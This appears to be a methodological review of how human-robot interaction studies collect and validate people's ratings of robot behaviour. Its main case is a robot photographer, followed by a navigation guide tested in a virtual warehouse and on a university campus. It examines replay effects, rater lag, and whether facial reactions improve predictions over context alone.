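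The researchers also did not show that the memory burden made the ratings worse. They had predicted that rating by action after each photo would give the best data for training a reaction model, but they found no significant difference between the four procedures. More frequent rating is still worth doing because it is easier on participants.

Their advice to run pilot studies to balance the effort of rating against the disruption is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the results. The effect on disruption was uncertain even in this study, so other researchers can't use its results to find the right balance for their own robot.

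The third recommendation is to have people rate all dimensions together for small slices of time, and to familiarise them with the process early. Rating all dimensions together has the strongest support of anything in the study, because it cut the rating time by about a third. But someone who gives three ratings in quick succession may let the first influence the other two, so that a funny head turn also seems more polite. The study provides no evidence for using small slices, because everyone rated single actions and no group rated longer stretches.

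People had already seen a demonstration but were still 97 seconds faster the second time, so the improvement seems to come from practice. But a full practice round to familiarise people with rating would take about 401 seconds and save only about 97, because without it they get the same practice from the first interaction they rate. A few practice ratings would make more sense.

### What a replay does to memory

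Showing people a recording of an interaction means they don't have to rate it from memory alone, but the recording can also change their opinion. *CORAE* (Sack, Parreira and colleagues, 2023) introduced a browser tool that lets two people who have just had a conversation each replay it and rate how the other came across. *How Did They Come Across?* (Parreira, Sack and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the recordings, in which a man read aloud from a task list while his partner frowned and looked away. He could see the frown properly only in the replay, and it may have changed his rating of his partner.

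The same could happen with Shutter. If a participant was looking at the monitor when the robot turned away, their face would show no reaction, but they might notice the turn in the replay and rate it 2. A reaction model that predicted a neutral rating from the neutral face would then be counted as wrong, even though its prediction matched the participant's reaction at the time.

The two tools also differ in whether people see themselves. CORAE shows only the other person, so that people's own image doesn't distract them. Participants in the photographer study saw two videos, one of the robot from behind their chair and one of their own reactions. Someone who can't remember what they thought of the joke can see themselves laughing at it and conclude that it was entertaining. That would make faces and ratings agree more than they would have at the time. None of the four procedures hid the participant's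 face, so it's impossible to tell how large this effect was. Future studies could avoid this by showing only the robot.

*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of what it's like to explain one's own reactions from a replay. Twelve people spent eight minutes watching videos of two robots at work while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They then explained 10 to 13 of their gaze shifts, including why they had looked away from one view and why they had looked at another. The questions came after the task because asking them during it could have changed where people looked.

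To help people remember, the tool selects gaze shifts only from the last five minutes, starts each replay five seconds before the shift, and draws the person's gaze on the video. Several participants still doubted their own explanations because they now knew how the clip ended. One could not tell whether the tool helped with remembering or "makes me fake remember". Zhou and colleagues conclude that such aids may reduce the problem but don't remove it.

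Attune also asks people how clearly they remember each moment and how confident they are in their explanation. Researchers could easily add the same questions to ratings of a robot. They could then check whether facial expressions match the ratings better for moments that people remember clearly, and leave out ratings that people admit were guesses.

Attune also uses a language model that learns from a person's first few explanations and suggests explanations for later gaze shifts, which the person can accept, edit or reject. This saves work, but Zhou and colleagues warn that people who no longer remember a moment can't check the suggestion. This feature is harder to recommend for collecting ratings, because a tired participant might accept suggested ratings that partly reflect the program's predictions.

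### When the robot has no separate actions

Ratings and reactions were easy to match in the photographer study because Shutter acted in separate steps, and the researchers knew when each one began and ended. They could cut the video of the participant's face at the same points, so they always knew which action a rating referred to, although a slow laugh could still run into the next action. Zhang and colleagues point out that other tasks are harder to divide into separate actions. A robot that accompanies someone through a crowd constantly adjusts its speed and direction, so there is no obvious place where one action stops and the next starts.

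One solution is to divide the interaction artificially. A dataset used in *STARS* (2026) consists of eight-second observations of a robot navigating around people in virtual reality, with participants' ratings of how competent and surprising the robot was and how clear its intentions were. This keeps the rating task simple. However, if the robot cuts someone off after two seconds and gives way five seconds later, a single competence rating has to cover both actions.

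People can also rate whole attempts at a task. For *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset about a medical robot that helps people find items and sometimes fails, participants answered a survey after each attempt. Five trained researchers then used the videos and the robot's logs to mark where each attempt began and ended and what kind of failure it contained. This is a good way to divide the work, because participants only have to report how they felt, which researchers would otherwise have to guess. But the survey doesn't show how a person's opinion changed during the attempt.

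In continuous annotation, the person watches the recording without dividing it up and moves a slider, mouse or joystick as their opinion changes. The computer stores the control's position and the time in the video. According to *Covfee* (Vargas Quiros, Tan and colleagues, 2022), researchers have traditionally used this method for emotional qualities such as arousal, meaning how calm or excited someone seems. People can also report their state during an interaction, as they did with a robot in *Evaluation of Affective State Estimations using an On-Line Reporting Device* (Zoghbi, Kulić and Croft). They then don't need to remember how they felt, but they have a second task while dealing with the robot.

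With CORAE, people rate an interaction afterwards by moving a slider while they watch a video of it. The slider has 15 positions, from −7 (disagreeable) to +7 (agreeable). People move it with the arrow keys, one step at a time, and only while the video is playing. The tool saves the position every second and whenever it changes, to the nearest video frame. In the first study, 24 people rated their partners straight after a video call. The researchers limited the calls to ten minutes so that people wouldn't lose interest while reviewing them.

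In CORAE, people rate only one dimension, because following two at once is demanding and could make both ratings worse. Rating a photographer on three dimensions would therefore take three complete viewings, or half an hour for a ten-minute interaction. This is the by-dimension order, which was the slower one in ELAN. Zhang and colleagues' advice to rate all dimensions together is thus hard to follow for tasks that need a slider.

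People also use sliders differently. One person may put a decent robot at +2 and another at +5, although both move the slider up when the robot improves. Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2019), in *PAGAN*, compared three ways of annotating videos and found that raters agreed more when the scale had no upper or lower limit and the analysis used relative changes instead of absolute values. The drawback for a learning robot is that relative changes show whether it got better or worse, but can't distinguish a consistently rude robot from a consistently charming one, because both produce a flat line.

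### Correcting for the rater's delay

Slider ratings lag behind the video, just as key presses lag behind a robot's actions. In *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, Mariooryad and Busso (2015) measured this delay in recorded conversations that had been rated for emotion. They picked five moments when the speaker's expression changed clearly and noted when each of six raters responded. The average delay was 3.18 seconds for activation (how calm or active the speaker seemed) and 3.45 seconds for valence (how negative or positive the speaker seemed). For one of these moments, the raters' valence delays ranged from 1.4 to 9.9 seconds.

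A typical stretch of speech in these recordings lasted 2.76 seconds, so an uncorrected rating often applied to the next stretch instead. With a robot, the same error could assign the penalty for a head turn to the joke that followed.

The simplest correction is to shift all the ratings back by a fixed amount. To shift them by three seconds, a researcher drops the first three seconds of ratings and the last three seconds of video, and pairs up what remains. Mariooryad and Busso also estimated the best shift from the data. They tried every delay from 0 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.04 seconds, and looked for the one at which the ratings and the speaker's facial action units had the most to do with each other:

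best delay = the τ that maximises I(X; Y_τ)

Here X stands for the facial measurements, Y_τ for the ratings shifted back by τ seconds, and I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If there were only one facial measurement, and it and the ratings followed a joint normal distribution, the formula that Mariooryad and Busso used would reduce to

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

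where ρ is the correlation between the two. Suppose that the correlation is 0.2 without a shift and 0.5 with a shift of four seconds. The mutual information then rises from 0.03 to 0.21 bits, and four seconds is the better estimate. When the curve had several peaks, they took the earliest, to favour short delays.

This gave delays of 5.4 seconds for activation and 4.1 seconds for valence with all raters combined. The delays ranged from under 2 to almost 11 seconds when estimated separately for each rater, and the slowest rater had also been slowest in the hand measurements.

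Correcting for the delay in the ratings usually helped a program recognise emotions from faces, but the elaborate corrections had no clear advantage over the simple one. In a test with two categories that combined activation and valence, the program was right 55.8% of the time without correction, 63.1% with a fixed shift of three seconds, 63.0% with the estimated delay and 61.0% with a separate delay for each rater. Shifting the ratings also changes which answers count as correct, so these figures show that the shifted ratings fit the faces better, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

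When researchers test whether people's facial expressions agree with their ratings, choosing the shift that makes the two agree most will exaggerate the agreement. Researchers can reduce this exaggeration by choosing the shift on one group of people and testing it on another.

The emotion raters judged the faces themselves, whereas people who rate a robot judge what the robot did, and their faces also respond to it with a delay. In the Robotaxi game, frowns most often came about a second and a half after a bad event. If a person moves the slider three and a half seconds after the event, the method will find a delay of only two seconds, which is the gap between the frown and the slider movement. Shifting the ratings by two seconds lines them up with the frown, which is right for training a reaction model. But a robot that used the shifted ratings directly as rewards would still assign them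 to whatever it was doing a second and a half after its mistake.

Measuring each rater's delay separately avoids both problems. In *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022), a study of laughter, the researchers marked exactly when the laughter started and stopped in six clips, then mixed these clips into each rater's work. They calculated each rater's average delay on these clips and shifted the rest of that rater's labels by the same amount. A robot study could use clips in which the robot makes an obvious mistake, such as dropping a cup.

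An average still assumes that a person's delay stays the same throughout. *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations* (2019) criticises earlier methods for this assumption, and for correcting the delay separately from predicting the emotion. All these delays were measured on people rating recordings of others. The delay may also vary when people rate their own interactions, because they know what is about to happen and may start to move the slider before the robot drops the cup. Test clips should therefore come from the person's own recording, since clips of a stranger's robot would not reveal these early movements.

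## Which ratings can serve as the standard?

Comparing people's reactions with their ratings makes sense only if the ratings reflect what people thought of the robot. Zhang and colleagues checked this in the photographer study by comparing participants' ratings of the four actions before each photo with their survey ratings of the whole photo. If both are sound, they should broadly agree.

### Do the per-action ratings add up?

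The survey had two statements for each performance dimension. For entertainment value, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the robot was entertaining and that it was amusing to interact with. The researchers combined the two answers into one overall rating. They then treated the per-action ratings as rewards, added up the four ratings for each photo without discounting, and correlated the totals with the overall ratings.

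The overall rating had correlations of 0.63 with proficiency, 0.67 with social appropriateness and 0.68 with entertainment value (p < 0.0001). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is 40%, 45% and 46%. Each rating therefore shares much of its variation with the overall rating, but leaves more than half of the variation in the overall rating unexplained.

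The rule for combining the ratings may be part of the problem. Suppose that a subject has four photos taken, with these invented ratings:

| Photo | Ratings of the four actions | Plain sum | Weighted sum | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 5.0 | 5 |
| B | 2, 5, 6, 6 | 19 | 5.4 | 6 |
| C | 6, 6, 5, 2 | 19 | 4.1 | 3 |
| D | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10 | 2.3 | 2 |

The formula for the correlation is

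r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x is the sum for a photo, y is its overall rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The plain sums average 17 and the overall ratings average 4. Photo A is 3 above the first average and 1 above the second, which contributes 3 × 1 to the top line. The other photos contribute 2 × 2, 2 × (−1) and (−7) × (−2), for a total of 19. The bottom line is √(66 × 10), or 25.7, so the correlation is 0.74.

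The plain sum gives photos B and C the same score, as it did for the two sittings described earlier, although the robot looked away just before taking photo C. The weighted sum multiplies the four ratings by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so that later actions count for more. Its correlation with the overall ratings is 0.94. Zhang and colleagues report only the plain sum.

Ordinary discounting would make things worse, because it gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, photo B scores 15.7 and photo C scores 16.9, so a robot would learn to prefer the sitting that ended badly. It would be better to estimate the weights from the study's 240 photos and test them on people left out of the estimate. Testing them on the same people would prove little, since fitted weights always fit the data used to estimate them at least as well as equal weights do.

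People's overall opinions may also follow the average of their ratings rather than the sum. Every photo followed exactly four actions, so the sum was always four times the average, and the check can't distinguish between them. The difference matters once a robot can choose how many actions to perform. Even the worst joke earns 1 point on a scale from 1 to 7, so a robot that maximised the sum could keep telling jokes and never take the photo. Subtracting 4 from every rating would give bad jokes negative scores, but the robot could still put off the photo indefinitely by telling decent ones.

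Some of the disagreement probably comes from the photograph itself. The survey asked how well the robot took the picture, while the four ratings covered only what it did beforehand. If the robot posed someone well and then produced a blurred photo, that person could reasonably rate the actions highly and the task poorly. Proficiency did have the lowest correlation of the three, although the differences are small.

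In other ways, the correlations may be too high. Zhang and colleagues give one figure per dimension, apparently calculated across all participants' photos. If one participant rates everything 6 and another rates everything 3, their totals are 24 and 12 and their overall ratings are 6 and 3. The totals and overall ratings correlate perfectly, even though neither participant has distinguished a good photo from a bad one. A robot that learns from one person needs to know which of its actions that person prefers, so it would be more useful to subtract each participant's average before calculating the correlations.

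The ratings were not independent either. Participants who left the per-action ratings until the end of an interaction had already answered the survey about each photo. Someone who remembered giving a photo a 6 might have chosen ratings for its actions to match.

### How people judge an experience as a whole

When moment-to-moment and overall ratings disagree, the overall rating is not necessarily the better one. *On the moment-to-moment measurement of emotion during person-product interaction* (Laurans, 2011) describes a study by Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) in which patients reported their pain during a surgical procedure and judged its overall level at the end. Their overall judgements did not reflect the average of the pain they had reported during the procedure, and remained stable over the next month. Asking for an overall rating promptly therefore does not solve the problem, because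 the discrepancy was already present when the procedure ended.

A well-known explanation for such discrepancies is the peak-end rule. Under this rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. If the head turn was the most intense moment in the example above, photo B scores 4, the average of 2 and 6, and photo C scores only 2. The subject would remember C as much worse, even though the two sittings have the same sum.

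Using a robot is usually much less intense than surgery, but Laurans also found a discrepancy between moment-by-moment and overall ratings of car navigation devices. Forty people drove around Delft, each with one of three devices. They rated the experience as a whole, then watched a video of the drive and moved a slider to show how they had felt at each moment. The Blaupunkt device had the worst slider ratings for most of the drive. Yet its average overall score was 52, no lower than the 46 for the Mio, which had better slider ratings until a difficult stretch of the first task. That stretch may have strongly affected people's opinion of the Mio. Laurans could not model the relationship between the slider ratings and overall scores because there were so few drivers per device and the slider ratings varied so much.

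An earlier experiment by Laurans shows that adding up ratings over a whole task can hide people's reactions to an important moment. Twenty-five students arranged long-stemmed flowers in two vases, one too small for them and the other surprisingly light. They then watched a recording and pressed one key wherever they remembered a good feeling and another for a bad one. Data from 23 of them were usable. In the eight seconds after they first tried to put the flowers in, 48% reported more bad feelings than good ones with the small vase, while 56% reported more good than bad with the light one. The difference between the vases was significant in those eight seconds (p = 0.001), but not when Laurans added up the key presses for the whole task, which also involved using a camera.

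This experiment is also a useful model for testing ratings. Laurans chose one vase to frustrate people and the other to please them, so the ratings could be checked against the expected reactions. A robot study could likewise include a few actions that almost everyone should find incompetent, and check that proficiency ratings fall at those moments.

Per-action ratings are the better standard for a robot that has to learn which action to change, since an overall rating doesn't identify the action at fault. An overall rating may be better for predicting whether people will want to use the robot again, because they will presumably decide from memory.

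### Ratings that people read off their own faces

Because participants in the photographer study saw their own faces in the replay, comparing their ratings with their reactions may be partly circular.

Even a slight influence can create agreement where there was none. Suppose that what people remember thinking of the robot has nothing to do with their expressions, but that each rating is 80% memory and 20% how pleased they look in the replay. If the two parts vary equally and independently, the correlation between faces and ratings is

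0.2 / √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.24

although the true correlation between faces and opinions is zero.

Some evidence suggests that seeing one's own face can change one's judgement. The University of Tokyo's *Incendiary reflection* system shows people their own face in real time, altered to look happy or sad. In a user study, the altered faces changed people's feelings and preferences. But the expression itself may not always be the cause. In *The Difference in Emotions Aroused by Self- and Automatically-Controlled Facial Expressions*, Ohashi and Sato (2019) had people watch their own face for 90 seconds during an unrelated task. Whether the expression was a smile or a sad face, people felt better when they had made it themselves than when a computer had generated it. Both experiments used live images, so neither measures how much a recorded laugh affects a rating of the joke that caused it.

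Studies that use replays differ in whether they show people their own faces. Laurans filmed people from behind and to the side, because anecdotal evidence suggested that seeing their own face or hearing their own voice would surprise and embarrass them. They might then think about their present situation instead of the experience they were meant to recall. In *Using Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models to Disentangle Affect Processes*, a study of married couples, the software placed the rating scale beside the spouse's own face on the screen. This layout is reasonable for helping people recall a conversation but poor for testing whether their faces reveal their feelings.

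Careful instructions can help a little. Video-cued recall became established through research on couples, notably a study by Gottman and Levenson (1985). People in that study watched a recording of their own conversation while turning a dial between very negative and very positive. *Another perspective*, a paper on such methods, explains that the researchers told couples to rate how they recalled feeling during the conversation, not how they felt while watching the recording. A robot study should give the same instruction, but people who have just watched themselves laugh can't easily disregard what they saw.

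A better solution is to hide the face for some of the ratings. In the photographer study, each participant could have rated three randomly chosen photos from a video of the robot alone, and the other three from a video that also showed their own face. This would have needed no new equipment, because a separate camera already filmed the robot. The researchers would also have had to remove the sound, since a laugh is as revealing as a smile, but participants could still have read the jokes, which ELAN displayed as text. The photograph would have remained a problem, because it shows the subject's face and people have to see the photograph to judge it.

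The researchers could then train a reaction model on ratings made without the face and test it on new people's ratings made with and without it. If the model predicted ratings more accurately when people had seen their faces, seeing them must have influenced the ratings. That influence would not necessarily be harmful, because seeing yourself laugh might remind you that you did enjoy the joke and so make your rating more accurate.

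One way to settle this would be to collect quick ratings of a few random actions during the interaction and see which kind of replay produces ratings closer to them. Another would be to alter the face in the replay, as the Tokyo system does. If people rate a joke as funnier when a computer has added a smile to their recorded face, they are basing the rating on the face they see in the replay. The alteration would have to be subtle, since Ohashi and Sato found that people who noticed the manipulation felt more helpless.

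### Who should rate the robot, and when?

Every way of collecting ratings involves a compromise between asking early, leaving people undisturbed and recording the right person's opinion:

| Method | When people rate | Interruption | Whose opinion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses | During the task | Competes with the task | The user's | Busy people press rarely |
| Pausing a simulation | Right after the behaviour | Stops the task, but also the robot and its surroundings | The user's | Needs a simulation |
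| Rating a replay | Minutes later | None if it waits until the end | The user's | Hindsight, and sight of one's own face |
| Survey | After the task | None | The user's | One rating covers many actions |
| Outside coders | Any time later | None | A spectator's | Relies on visible signs |

Pausing a simulation avoids most of the memory problem. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) froze a virtual warehouse before and after each change in a robot guide's behaviour and asked for ratings in the headset. Each behaviour lasted 20 or 40 seconds, so people had little to remember. But when the simulation resumed, they had just been thinking about how competent the robot was, which could affect how they reacted to it. They might also work out that a question means the robot is about to do something different, and watch it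 more closely.

People may also rate a simulated robot differently from a real one. In *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) tested this with a wheeled robot in a laboratory and a virtual copy of both, which people explored with a keyboard. Competence ratings did not differ significantly between people who met the real robot and those who met the virtual one. But when the task was only to follow the robot, people rated the virtual one as better at understanding social situations (2.60 against 2.11 on a five-point scale). A simulation may therefore be adequate for rating one dimension but misleading for another.

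The same experiment compared people who took part in an encounter with people who only watched it. It had 160 participants in four groups of 40. Two groups interacted with the real or virtual robot. Each person in the other two groups watched a video of one of those encounters, filmed from the chest of the person who took part or from the viewpoint of their virtual character. Everyone rated the robot's competence from 1 to 7.

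In the first task, people followed the robot around obstacles. People who watched the real robot on video rated its competence higher than did those who had followed it (5.05 versus 4.65, p = 0.05). In the second task, the robot led people to four artworks and asked them to count objects in each. This time, the people who took part gave higher ratings than those who watched (5.56 versus 5.20, p = 0.022, with the real and virtual robots combined).

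The differences are small, and the first one only just reaches significance. It may also be due to recruitment, because Tsoi and colleagues used flyers and word of mouth to recruit the people who met the real robot, and recruited everyone else online. But an earlier study by Tsoi's team found the same pattern with a different, simulated robot that people also had to follow. Spectators were more generous in one task and stricter in the other, so researchers can't correct their ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

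Average ratings also don't show how closely each spectator agreed with the person they watched, which matters most for choosing a standard. The researchers could have calculated this, since each spectator watched a particular person's encounter, but they report only differences between groups. Group averages can match even if the spectators misjudge every individual. For example, if two people rate the robot 2 and 6, and the spectators of their encounters rate it 6 and 2, both groups average 4, but a robot that learned from the spectators would get both people's wishes backwards.

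The user's own ratings should be the standard wherever they are available. Outside coders are still useful when the user can't easily rate a recording, as with young children, and for questions that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether the robot dropped something. But several coders can agree and still all be wrong.

Self-annotation doesn't fit neatly on either side of this divide, because people who watch a replay become spectators of their own encounter. Shutter's subjects watched footage of the robot from a camera behind their chair, a view they never had during the interaction, so their ratings might have moved towards a spectator's. Tsoi and colleagues did not have people rate recordings of their own interactions, so their results can't show whether this happens.

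Even the user's own rating is an imperfect measure of a fixed opinion. Metz and colleagues point out that there may be no true reward to discover when people can judge success only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. They also suggest treating a person's state, such as exhaustion, as part of the conditions under which that person gives feedback. A participant who has already rated 20 of Shutter's actions may score the next joke differently than they would have at the start.

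Researchers can measure this inconsistency by having people rate some of the same clips twice. If a person's first and second ratings correlate at 0.7, a model that predicted their settled opinion perfectly should correlate with a single rating at only about 0.84, the square root of 0.7. Zhang and colleagues did not collect repeat ratings, but they found that the two survey statements for each dimension received very similar answers, with a consistency score (Cronbach's alpha) of at least 0.93 out of 1. However, people who agree that a robot is "entertaining" will naturally also agree that it is "amusing", even if they would change both answers the next day. The per-action ratings had only one question per dimension, so they lacked even this check. Without repeat ratings, it's impossible to tell how much of a reaction model's error comes from misreading faces and how much from people's inconsistency.

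## Do reactions predict ratings better than the situation alone does?

A robot photographer can predict that turning its head away will earn it a poor rating for proficiency without looking at anyone, because it has a record of what it just did and can learn from earlier subjects how people usually rate that action. The robot's own action, position and goal are context features, meaning information it already has about the situation. Reading faces is worthwhile only if it makes predictions more accurate than context features alone do. Most studies show only that a model with access to reactions does better than guessing, which is a much easier test.

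### Predicting the photographer's ratings

Zhang and colleagues trained a reaction model to predict the ratings, from 1 to 7, that Shutter's subjects gave its actions. The model was a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information from each step to the next. For each action, it received measurements of the subject's face, head and gaze over time, along with a code for which of the six types of action the robot had performed. The researchers trained it on 39 of the 40 participants, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every participant. This is a realistic test because a robot photographer will mostly meet strangers.

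The researchers compared the network with three ways of guessing: picking a number from 1 to 7 at random, drawing a random rating from the training data, and always giving the average training rating. For proficiency, the network's mean absolute error was 1.16 points, significantly lower than all three. For social appropriateness and entertainment value, it significantly beat the two random methods but not the average. The robot might therefore have estimated how entertaining a joke was about as well by always guessing the average rating.

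The constant guess with the lowest mean absolute error is the median, the middle rating when all of them are in order, rather than the average. If five people give ratings of 1, 6, 6, 7 and 7, guessing the average of 5.4 is off by 1.76 points on average, while guessing the median of 6 is off by 1.4. Zhang and colleagues trained the network to minimise absolute error, so even with useless inputs it would have learned to output something close to the median. If the proficiency ratings were lopsided, this could account for part of its lead.

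When the researchers trained a separate model for each of the four annotation procedures, the errors ranged from 1.14 to 1.35 for proficiency, 1.15 to 1.27 for social appropriateness and 0.91 to 1.28 for entertainment. None of the differences between procedures was significant, but each model was trained on only 240 actions from 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. A lower error wouldn't necessarily have meant better ratings either, because someone who is tired of rating and gives every action a 5 is very easy to predict.

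### What the network received besides the face

The network's input included the robot's action, which none of the three guesses used. This alone could explain why the network did better. Suppose that two head turns get proficiency ratings of 2 and 3, two attempts to centre the subject's face both get a 6, and two requests to smile both get a 5. Always guessing the overall average, 4.5, is off by 1.33 points on average. Guessing each action's average (2.5 for head turns, 6 for centring and 5 for smile requests) is off by only 0.17, without using people's reactions at all.

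Zhang and colleagues' paper doesn't report how well a model predicts ratings from the action alone. A simple comparison would be to train the same network with the action codes but without the facial measurements, and test it on the same people. An even simpler baseline would predict the median training rating for each of the six types of action. If the full network had a significantly lower error than both, that would show that the reactions improve the predictions.

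A face can reveal what the robot did, so testing a network on faces alone would not settle the question. Subjects probably smile when Shutter tells them to, whatever they think of its photography, and their eyes may follow its head when it turns away. A network could learn to recognise the action from these movements and predict the usual rating for it. A better check would be to give the trained network the correct action with the face of a different subject reacting to the same type of action. If its predictions got no worse, it would be using the face only for what subjects' reactions to that type of action have in common.

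In some experiments, the situation and the person's opinion are almost impossible to separate. For *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), researchers recorded people's faces and gaze during ten conversations with robots. One robot acted out all five scenarios designed to be unpleasant, and a different robot acted out the five pleasant ones. The researchers placed both robots at the same height and distance and expected the difference between them to matter little. But anyone who knew which robot was talking could have guessed whether a conversation was meant to be pleasant without seeing the person.

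A fixed rating for each action is also limited because it gives a joke the same reward whether the subject loved it or hated it. Reactions can add something only when different people, or the same person on different occasions, judge the same behaviour differently, so a reaction model has to do better than fixed ratings in those cases.

### Following a robot through a virtual warehouse

*Predicting Human Perceptions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (2025), the final version of the virtual warehouse study, gives the fullest comparison of faces with context. Zhang and colleagues had 60 people follow the robot guide past shelves and other pedestrians to a destination that only the robot knew. The robot usually drove there efficiently, but every 40 seconds it either spun on the spot or went the wrong way for 20 seconds. At pauses four seconds before and eight seconds after each change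 of behaviour, people rated from 1 to 5 how competent the robot was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were.

This produced nearly 3,000 ratings, each paired with data from the eight seconds before it. The researchers call the dataset SEAN TOGETHER. The facial data came from the headset, which tracked people's eyes and lips. The navigation data consisted of the positions of the robot, the person and anyone nearby, the direction of the destination, and a map of the obstacles around the robot.

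To find out how much a human could infer from the same information, the researchers recruited 100 judges online and showed them 120 of these clips. Some judges saw only the follower's facial movements, replayed on a computer-generated head. Others saw only a moving map, and the rest saw both. Ten judges rated each clip in each version, and they earned a bonus of 12.5 cents for every correct prediction.

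The researchers tested several machine learning models on the same 120 clips. The random forest generally did best. It is a collection of decision trees, here 100 of them, each of which sorts examples by asking a series of questions about the data. The forest combines the trees' answers into one prediction. The table gives the mean absolute errors in points:

| Rating | Predictor | Face only | Navigation only | Both |
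|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Human judges | 1.74 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Competence | Random forest | 1.43 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Surprise | Human judges | 1.53 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Surprise | Random forest | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Clear intentions | Human judges | 1.64 | 1.19 | 1.07 |
| Clear intentions | Random forest | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.14 |

Random draws from the training ratings were off by 1.60 to 1.81 points, so judges who saw only the face predicted competence no better than chance. Navigation data were far more useful than faces to both the judges and the forest.

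Adding the face to the navigation data significantly improved the judges' predictions only for the robot's intentions. Part of that gain may come from seeing the robot's route twice, since judges in the combined version watched the map, then the face, and then both side by side. With the face added, the random forest improved slightly on competence but not on the other two ratings. Zhang and colleagues also tested three kinds of neural network. Across the four models and three ratings, adding the face lowered the error in eight of twelve comparisons and raised it in four.

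The forest's error of 1.43 points when predicting from faces alone is weak evidence that it learned anything about competence from them. Its predictions look better than random draws, but always guessing the same rating could also beat random draws. If ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, random draws would be off by 1.6 points on average, and always answering 3 would be off by only 1.2. The study doesn't compare the forest with a constant guess.

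### Why the face added so little

The experiment made the robot's behaviour unusually informative about the ratings. Most people can agree that a guide that spins on the spot is doing badly, so someone who saw the route could predict many of the ratings without knowing anything about the follower. Facial reactions could therefore add little to the predictions. People's opinions of a joke or a pizza probably vary much more, so the robot's behaviour would predict them less well.

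Faces were also hard to read in this setting. Zhang and colleagues note that a person looking down might be watching the robot or the floor. The headset captured facial movements less finely than a good camera might, and the computer-generated head may have shown even less detail. The judges' failure to read competence from faces shows how little this display conveyed, and they might have done better with ordinary video.

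More importantly, the "navigation only" data still contained reactions. It included where followers stood and which way they faced, and the judges' map also showed the direction of their gaze. Someone who stops, hangs back or turns around when the robot goes the wrong way is reacting to it. The study therefore compared facial expressions with everything else, including bodily reactions. The researchers would have to remove the follower from the data to learn what the situation alone can predict.

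The small gain in predicting competence from adding the face could also come from recognising individual raters rather than learning from their expressions. Each of the 60 followers contributed two of the 120 test clips, and the models had trained on other clips of the same people. The facial data included eye positions in millimetres and pupil size, which differ from person to person, so a model could in principle use them to recognise a generous rater. Testing the models with and without faces on new people would rule this out.

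### Telling good from bad

The researchers tested the models on new people and reported the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. When a model is used to detect low ratings, precision is the share of its "low" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of low ratings that it finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose people rate the robot low at 40 of 100 moments. A model predicts a low rating at 30 moments, and 20 of those predictions are correct. Its precision is 20/30, or 0.67, its recall is 20/40, or 0.5, and its F1 is 0.57. A model that never predicted a low rating would be right 60% of the time, but its F1 would be 0. With more than two categories, researchers often average the F1 scores for each category.

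Neither the judges nor the random forest predicted exact ratings well. When predicting competence from the face alone, the judges had an F1 of 0.16, against 0.18 for random draws. With both kinds of data, the judges reached 0.29 and the forest 0.38. The face alone was more useful to the forest for predicting surprise, with an F1 of 0.29 against 0.19 for random draws, so expressions may be a better guide to surprise than to competence.

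Zhang and colleagues then divided the ratings into low (1 or 2) and all others (3 to 5). The judges' predictions now scored 0.69 for competence, 0.64 for surprise and 0.69 for intentions. The models' average score on people left out of training rose from 0.25 to 0.62. Much of this increase comes from having fewer categories, because random guessing scores about 0.2 with five equally common categories and about 0.5 with two. Still, two categories may be enough for a robot to apologise, explain itself or ask the person what is wrong when it detects that it is probably doing badly.

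The models in this test always had both faces and navigation data, so the scores don't show whether faces help with new people. The closest comparison is a random forest trained later without faces and with a narrower view of the surroundings. Its scores on new people in the warehouse were 0.69 for competence, 0.59 for surprise and 0.65 for intentions, an average of 0.64. The two tests differ in other ways, but comparing them gives no evidence that a robot needs to see a new person's face to tell a low rating from a higher one.

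Human judges still had an advantage in unusual cases. The researchers looked at clips where the judges' and the forest's errors differed by more than one point. In 64% of the clips where the forest did better, the robot mostly did one thing, with minor interruptions such as driving around an obstacle. In 68% of the clips where the judges did better, the robot showed more than one behaviour or the person did something unexpected, such as getting in its way. A few thousand training examples include few such cases, but people can draw on what they know about the world.

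### Leaving faces out on campus

The narrower view in the later forest matched what a real robot could see. The researchers had built one with front and rear cameras, and they took it to a pedestrian tunnel and an entrance corridor at Yale. They asked passers-by to follow it to a red cross on the floor. The robot showed a green light while driving and a red light when it had stopped for its follower to answer the three questions on a mobile device. Forty-five people gave 235 sets of ratings.

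The models used no facial data, partly because the earlier results suggested that faces mattered less and partly because the robot often couldn't see them. For telling low ratings from others, the F1 scores were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Competence | Surprise | Clear intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Warehouse | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Warehouse | Campus | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Campus | Campus | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

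The scores on campus varied widely between followers, with standard deviations between 0.33 and 0.41, partly because each person gave only about five sets of ratings. With so few, a single wrong prediction could change a person's score a lot. The demonstration shows that a robot can collect and use such data outside a laboratory, but the predictions were not yet reliable for individuals.

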